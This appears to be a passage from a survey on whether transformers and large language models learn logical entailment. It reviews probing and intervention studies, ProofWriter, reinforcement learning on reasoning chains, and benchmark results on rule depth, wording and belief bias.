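In their experiments, transformers also needed less memory than LSTMs to reach high accuracy. When each symbol's position was marked as a fraction of the string's length, transformers were nearly perfect on strings longer than any in training, but with two standard ways of marking positions they did not generalise well. This supports Bhattamishra and colleagues' suspicion that transformers fail on longer strings because of how positions are marked rather than because of nesting.

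### Reading a network's vectors and changing them

Researchers often use a probe to find out what a trained network does. The probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as whether a statement is provable, from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the vectors contain information about that fact in a form the probe can extract.

Even when a probe finds information in a network's vectors, later layers may not use it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with that information, such as the number of rules, a problem that also arises when judging the network itself. And a powerful probe could do the deduction on its own, because the vectors also contain the facts and rules. Vompa and Tammet cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues showing that, with no restriction on how researchers match vectors to the steps of an algorithm,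 they can match any network to any algorithm, even a network that can't do the task. Researchers therefore usually prefer simple linear probes, which can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.

Intervening on a network is a better test of whether it uses the information found inside it. Researchers run the network on two problems, copy selected vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. For example, suppose that nothing in a second bakery makes the kitchen smell of bread, but its window is open. If a vector copied from the run on the first bakery makes the network answer that the neighbours notice, the network must use something in that vector. However, a network may have several ways to reach the same answer, so changing one may have little effect. Vompa and Tammet warn of this because their own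 networks seem to use more than one procedure. They read those networks' representation of provable statements without intervening.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered points, each with at most two branches below it. The transformer receives the connections in random order, along with the root and a goal at the end of some branch, and has to write the path from root to goal. This resembles deduction with one-condition rules, where a connection from 3 to 8 stands for "if 3, then 8". The network has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of paths in new trees completely right.

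To choose even the first step, the network has to find which branch leads to the goal, and it does this by working backwards. Suppose the path from the root to the goal is 3, 8, 5, 12. Layer 1 stores each connection's starting point together with its end point, and copies the goal, 12, to the position where the network will write its answer. Layer 2 looks up which point leads to 12 and adds 5. Layer 3 adds 8 and layer 4 adds 3. The network has then connected the goal to the root, and it writes 8 as the next step.

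Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account on each layer separately. If layer 3 supplies the point two connections above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same point in that position, even if they differ elsewhere. When they swapped outputs between such trees, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five connections.

Five is also the most steps the network can take at one per layer, since the first layer does the preparation. For longer paths, the network builds other pieces of the path at positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas, and joins them to the main piece in its last layers. A linear probe could read these pieces quite accurately. When the group replaced them with vectors from other trees, the network's predictions changed noticeably on paths of more than five connections but hardly at all on shorter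 ones, so the network does use them. If the joined path still doesn't reach the root, the network uses a heuristic that favours branches that don't end immediately. This heuristic is a statistical feature in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, and the same network also contains a correct procedure.

The hand-built BERT works forwards from the facts, while this network works backwards from the goal. Working backwards suits this task because every point in a tree has only one point above it, so there is never a choice to make. It is harder with definite clauses, because several rules may have the same conclusion and a rule may have several conditions that all need proofs. The study shows that training can produce a real multi-step procedure, but for a much easier kind of deduction than SimpleLogic's. The group also analysed only problems that list the connections from the bottom of the tree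 upwards, though they saw signs that the network works similarly in other cases.

### A truth table inside a transformer

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) examined a two-layer transformer they had trained to judge whether a formula is satisfiable, a task closer to propositional entailment. Each formula joins ten clauses with "and", each clause joins two variables or negated variables with "or", and there are at most five variables. After training on 1.2 million labelled formulas, the transformer reached 99.76% accuracy on new ones.

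The first layer collects each clause at the position of its second variable. The vectors there identify the clause perfectly, except that they don't reliably preserve the order of its parts. "p or q" and "q or p" have much the same vector, which fits their logical equivalence, although the network was given no rule that order doesn't matter.

The second layer then appears to evaluate the formula in different situations. Five variables allow 32 situations, and the answer depends on just 34 of the layer's 512 units. Each unit activates for formulas that are true in certain situations, and a single strongly active unit is enough for the answer "satisfiable". This is close to checking whether any row of a truth table is true. Evans and colleagues had built a similar evaluation into PossibleWorldNet, but this transformer learned it from labels alone.

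Palumbo and colleagues tested the account by replacing parts of the network with what their description predicts. When they replaced the first layer's output with a standard vector for each clause, the final answer changed for about 4% of formulas. For the second layer, they compared two descriptions of the 34 units:

| Description of when a unit is active | Predicts at least one unit wrongly | Changes the final answer when substituted |
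|---|---|---|
| When any of a set of situations makes the formula true | 31% of formulas | 0.3% |
| According to a more complicated rule about those situations | 18% of formulas | 1.3% |

The simpler description predicts what the units do less accurately but reproduces the network's answers better. Comparing the descriptions only on those answers would therefore have led to choosing the one that is less accurate about the internal steps. The substitutions also worked well only when the group set the active units to a higher value than the one they had used to define "active". Without this, between 13% and 25% of the answers changed. "Evaluates the formula in different situations" therefore summarises the network well but does not describe it exactly.

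Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a transformer can learn the relation itself, because an entailment can be tested by testing satisfiability. But the method works only because there are so few situations. With more variables, a network of fixed size would soon have too few units to list them all. Faster procedures for formulas of this kind don't list the situations, but training didn't require one because listing them was enough. A test on larger formulas could therefore suggest that the network had learned only shortcuts, when it had learned a correct method that doesn't scale.

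### Logic problems in large language models

*A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, studied Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, none of which had been trained specially for logic. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The task is to find the truth value of C. After seeing a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, in this case "A is true".

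The researchers looked at the moment just before the model writes the first word. To get that word right, the model must already have found the right rule and the right fact. They found four groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights:

- One group finds the rule whose conclusion is the variable in the question.
- Another moves information about that rule to the position where the answer will begin.
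- A third attends to the relevant facts.
- The last picks out the variable that the answer should start with.

In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the four groups contain 13 heads. The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first word from A to D, and recorded the output of every head. They then ran the original problem but replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the four groups with the recorded ones. The model kept 94% of its preference for A over D. When they also replaced the third group, it kept 17%, and when they replaced any other group instead, it preferred D.

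Swapping C for E changes which rule applies, so this test mainly shows how the model finds the right rule and fact, and shows less about whether it understands "or". The researchers examined that more directly in the largest model, which had to solve problems with both "and" and "or". This model has additional heads that attend to these two words, and those heads strongly affected the answer when the researchers swapped one word for the other.

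The language models wrote correct proofs for only 70% to 86% of the problems, even though each problem needs only one rule and the two smaller models were tested only on the version with "or". Three-layer transformers trained specifically on the task were almost perfect, but their steps were harder to separate, so an orderly internal procedure doesn't always come with a high score. These small networks begin to work out partial answers before they reach the question, while the language models do very little until they reach the variable in the question.

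## Models that write out their steps

In most of these experiments, the networks had to answer without writing out any steps. A network that first writes down intermediate conclusions can use them as new premises. This removes a limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute. Writing out steps makes answers much more accurate, especially on problems deeper than those in training. The best models of early 2026 made few errors on problems that chain twenty rules together, but they still made many when given very long lists of reworded premises.

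### Deriving one conclusion at a time

Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters to prove statements from RuleTaker's facts and rules. Their system, ProofWriter, has two versions. One writes the answer and a complete proof together. The other writes a single conclusion that follows from applying one rule once. A simple program then adds that conclusion to the facts and runs the network again, repeating this until the network writes "None".

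Suppose Charlie is blue and big. The rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet. The network first writes "Charlie is kind", then "Charlie is young", then "Charlie is quiet". When nothing is left to derive, the program looks for the tested statement among the conclusions. If it is there, the answer is "true", and the steps that led to it are the proof. If neither the statement nor its negation is there, the closed-world answer is "false".

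The group trained both versions on rulebases with questions up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5. In this table of accuracies in percent, a proof counts as correct only if it matches a reference proof exactly:

| Depth | Answer, in one go | Answer, step by step | Proof, in one go | Proof, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
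| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

At depth 5, the one-go version gave a correct answer without a correct proof on at least 45% of the questions. The group also tested it on each step of its proofs as a separate question. It confirmed every step in only about half of the correct depth-5 proofs, so even a correct proof didn't always reflect inferences the network would make on its own. The step-by-step version doesn't have this problem, because its proofs consist of inferences it made.

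This version has an advantage at depth 5 because each round requires only one rule application, so a deeper problem needs more rounds but not harder ones. Depth 5 was also not entirely new to it, because it had trained on every conclusion of its rulebases. Some of those conclusions were as deep as 7, although the questions stopped at depth 3.

The step-by-step version also did well on the hand-written circuit with 12 rules, where training on deeper questions had lowered the accuracy of Clark and colleagues' models. It scored 97.1%, compared with 83.3% for a version that was trained on questions up to depth 5 and produced its output in one go. The step-by-step method is inefficient, though, because it derives every fact it can before using the question, and the list of facts may grow too long for the network to read.

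Large language models can write such steps after seeing a few worked examples in their instructions. In 2023, Saparov and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond the examples. Their test set has six types of deduction rule, with proofs of depth 2 to 5 and width 2 to 5, according to *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Width is roughly how many statements a step combines. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this study and an earlier one by Saparov and He. The models could combine familiar rules into new proofs but were unreliable with rules missing from the examples. They could often carry out single steps but struggled to choose the right one when several were possible.

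### Learning to write steps from the final answer alone

ProofWriter's training data contained every correct step. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own steps and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) asked why this training should ever produce correct steps.

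They analysed a task with two separate chains of n points each. The transformer reads all the links between points, in any order, and then a starting point. It writes one point after another until it writes the end of either chain, and is rewarded if that chain is the one it started on. Like finding paths in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, this amounts to deduction with rules that each have one condition.

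A transformer can earn the reward by following the links forward, but also by much less efficient methods. One that mostly steps backwards and occasionally forwards will still reach the right end eventually, as long as it stays on its chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to forward steps if a share c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The training time needed to bring the chance of a wrong step below ε grows no faster than n²/(cε²). The trained transformer also solves problems that start further from the end than any in training.

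The easy problems are necessary because an untrained transformer sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it does so with a probability of 20% at each step, it will complete three steps without a jump about half the time, but forty steps only about once in 7,500 attempts. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so it receives the reward half the time by chance. A slightly stronger tendency to step forward therefore changes the average reward noticeably on short problems and hardly at all on long ones. If every training problem needs at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the transformer's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

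The proof covers a simple one-layer transformer that is already slightly biased toward forward steps over backward ones. It also treats all points alike, so what it learns near the end of a chain automatically applies everywhere else. Its success on longer chains is therefore much less surprising than an ordinary network's would be.

An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gives some support to the result outside this idealised setting. The model had to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which a variable may depend on several others. On problems of complexity 15, it scored 52.9% after training only on problems of that complexity, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15. It scored 91.6% after training on a mixture from 1 to 10, which included nothing as hard as the test. Training only on very easy problems failed, although in the theory easy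 problems alone are enough.

Zhang and colleagues' BERT also learned from correct answers alone, and it picked up statistical features. One important difference is that BERT had no room to write intermediate conclusions, so training could never reward a procedure that needs them. But definite clauses are also harder than chains, because a rule may have several conditions, a case the proof doesn't cover.

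### Encoders and decoders with unfamiliar words

BERT, with its two-way attention, is an encoder. Most large language models are decoders, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, so Roy and colleagues expected encoders to be better at deduction. They trained several small models on 40,000 SimpleLogic problems up to depth 7 and tested them up to depth 11. In a second test, strings of random characters such as "a#d}" replaced the adjectives. They also tested larger models without any training on the task. Accuracies in percent were:

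| Model | Type | Trained on the task | English words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | yes | 71 | 61 |
| BART | encoder and decoder | yes | 74 | 55 |
| Flan-T5 | encoder and decoder | yes | 76 | 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | decoder | yes | 73 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | presumably decoder | no | 64 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | presumably decoder | no | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | presumably decoder | no | 100 | 100 |

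Roy and colleagues conclude that models with encoders are more robust, and that decoders match them only at large scale. The small models give mixed support for this. BERT did best on random characters, staying above chance until depth 7, while Qwen3-1.7B fell to chance by depth 3. But BERT had the lowest score of the four on English words, and it tied with Qwen3-1.7B at ranking provable queries above unprovable ones on random characters. The models differ in size, pretraining and type, so Vompa and Tammet's finding that two-way attention helps an otherwise identical network is better evidence.

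Comparing the large models doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 write out long reasoning before they answer and GPT-4.1 does not. Claude's loss of 28 points shows that size and written reasoning together don't guarantee robustness to new vocabulary. Some of that loss may come from difficulty reading and copying the strings, which the models process in many small pieces. GPT-5 took about 91 hours per test set to get its perfect score, compared with ten minutes for BERT, though on different hardware.

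### More rules, more depth and irrelevant premises

Many tests of logical reasoning vary the vocabulary, depth and irrelevant material all at once. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) points out that this makes the cause of an error hard to identify. To avoid that, Zheng and colleagues generated 2,880 problems in which they controlled each factor separately. The problems use "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", but only with properties of single things, such as "is perishable". Each problem has a chain of 5 to 20 rules and 5 to 20 additional conditions or alternatives. It can also include up to 20 irrelevant rules that mention some of the same properties.

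The possible answers are "true" (the premises entail the statement), "false" (they entail its negation) and "unknown" (neither), so guessing would score about 33%. Accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Reasoning mode | All problems | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
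| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

The two best models were also stable as depth and width increased. Between the smallest and largest problems, Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode lost 13.

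GPT-5.4 gained 37 points from its reasoning mode. Without it, the model answered "unknown" to 88% of the statements that the premises refute. To answer "false", a model has to derive the statement's negation, and failing to derive the statement isn't enough. In high mode, GPT-5.4 still answered "unknown" to 6% of the refuted statements.

Other errors came from using knowledge outside the premises. One problem includes the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2. DeepSeek-V3.2, in reasoning mode, used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd to conclude that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The correct answer was "unknown", because the premises don't include that fact.

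Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went to much greater lengths with a simpler kind of inference. Their problems describe a queue in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours, and ask whether one named person is in front of another. A second version says the same thing in other words, for example "Bob is behind Amy". These are GPT-5.4's accuracies in percent:

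| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

The high scores are weak evidence that the models carry out long chains of inference, because the questions are always about the people at the two ends of the queue. Each of these people appears in only one sentence, and that sentence shows whether the person is first or last. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. The failures with 2,048 people are more striking because finding one sentence would have been enough to answer the question. Those problems also presented the information differently from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only cause.

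Wording affected earlier models even on short lists. GPT-4.1 averaged 93.1% on queues of up to 1,024 people described with "in front of", but only 70.9% when the same queues were described as running from left to right. Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on other relations, such as comparisons, and tested it on "in front of". After training on correct answers, the model scored 100% on the relations in the training data, but its accuracy on "in front of" stayed at about 55%. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct and consistent answers, raised it to 81.2%. The two methods used different data and amounts of computing, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

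Models still make many mistakes on harder logic problems. On the main part of *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, seven models scored between 44.6% and 77.6%. Models that wrote more weren't reliably more accurate. The two most accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, typically wrote less than half as much as GLM-5.3.

### Believable conclusions and nonsense words

Entailment doesn't depend on whether a conclusion is true in reality. "All mammals walk, and whales are mammals" entails that whales walk. "All things with an engine need oil, and cars need oil" does not entail that cars have engines, even though cars do have engines. People often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

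In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 language models on 160 short arguments, half of which used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%, GPT-OSS-20B 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.8% and the smallest Llama model 51.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of an argument 99% of the time, compared with 81% for Llama 3.3 70B.

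Poddar and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, by up to 47 percentage points. For the weaker models, this gap probably reflects a tendency to call arguments invalid rather than belief bias. The study classed nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, and most of those where they conflicted were valid. Based on the published counts, a model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap, scored 82% and 35%, and correctly labelled only 16% of the valid arguments.

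Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect separately for valid and invalid arguments, which avoids this problem. They also compared direct answers with answers after written steps. Accuracies in percent were:

| Argument | Conclusion in reality | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
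|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid | false | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid | true | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid | false | 98.0 | 100 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Belief clearly influenced the direct answers, and writing out steps removed most of the effect. Some of the labels follow the traditional convention that "all canines are dogs" implies that canines exist, which modern logic doesn't assume. A model that followed the modern convention would reject some arguments labelled valid. But it would do this whether their conclusions were true or false, so the convention can't explain the gap between arguments with true conclusions and those with false ones.

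To look for the cause inside the models, the group also took the average difference between a model's internal vectors when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid, and did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. Adding the "true statement" difference to a model's vectors could make it call an invalid argument valid. The models therefore seem to use partly the same internal signal for "this follows" and "this is true". The similarity remained when the models wrote out steps, so the steps may work around the confusion without removing it.

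### Finding a proof and judging an entailment

A model that judges invalid arguments correctly should ideally be able to say why they fail. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) therefore asked language models both to judge validity and to construct countermodels, which are situations where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Ordinary chat models judged validity well but were much worse at constructing countermodels, so they may have reached many of their correct verdicts without considering such situations. Models trained to reason at length did well on both tasks.

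Models of 2026 also write long mathematical proofs that are accepted by a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof checked by one such program, Lean. Such a proof establishes its conclusion with certainty, but finding one does not show that a model can reliably judge arbitrary entailments.

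If one proof attempt in a thousand is valid, a checker can reject the other 999 and the theorem is still proved. A model that judges entailments has no such checker, so each wrong verdict counts as an error. A failed search also doesn't show that the premises don't entail the conclusion, since there may be an undiscovered proof. In full first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds a proof of every entailment, but no procedure can recognise every non-entailment. So a model might prove a difficult theorem after many attempts and still misjudge a simple argument with a believable conclusion. A model could also judge all short arguments correctly without being able to find a long proof.

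### Whether written steps or a solver count as learning

There is a good case that a model has learned entailment if it succeeds by writing out its steps. The network generates every symbol and uses the text only as memory, as a person uses paper to fill in a truth table. The requirements for having learned entailment concern the answers, not how quickly the model produces them. Because transformers with a fixed number of layers are limited in what they can compute without written steps, requiring immediate answers would also largely settle the question in advance.

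One objection is that the network may have learned only to take single steps. In the step-by-step version of ProofWriter, the network derives conclusions until it signals that it can derive no more. The surrounding program then labels a statement as not following if it isn't among those conclusions. This objection is weaker for models such as GPT-5.4, which control what they derive and when they stop. For them, it matters more whether the verdict depends on the written steps, as it does by design in step-by-step ProofWriter.

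Jiang and Zhai propose a strict standard that requires a model to answer correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. A test can only show that a model violates this standard, never that it meets it. GPT-5.4 violates it, since it failed on the queues of 2,048 people even though it had room left to write. People would make mistakes on such lists too, but usually because they lost their place rather than because they misunderstood "in front of". The same could be true of the model, so its failure is better evidence that it is unreliable than that it doesn't know the rule.

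In systems such as Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model translates a problem into formulas and a symbolic solver decides whether the conclusion follows. The combined system may judge entailment very reliably, but programmers wrote the solver's procedure for ruling out countermodels, and the solver would return the same result for the same formulas whoever had written them. The model has arguably learned something about logic, since a correct translation requires knowing what "every", "or" and "unless" mean. But translating and judging are separate skills. In the tests by Rabern and colleagues, ordinary chat models were much worse at translating arguments into formulas than at judging them.
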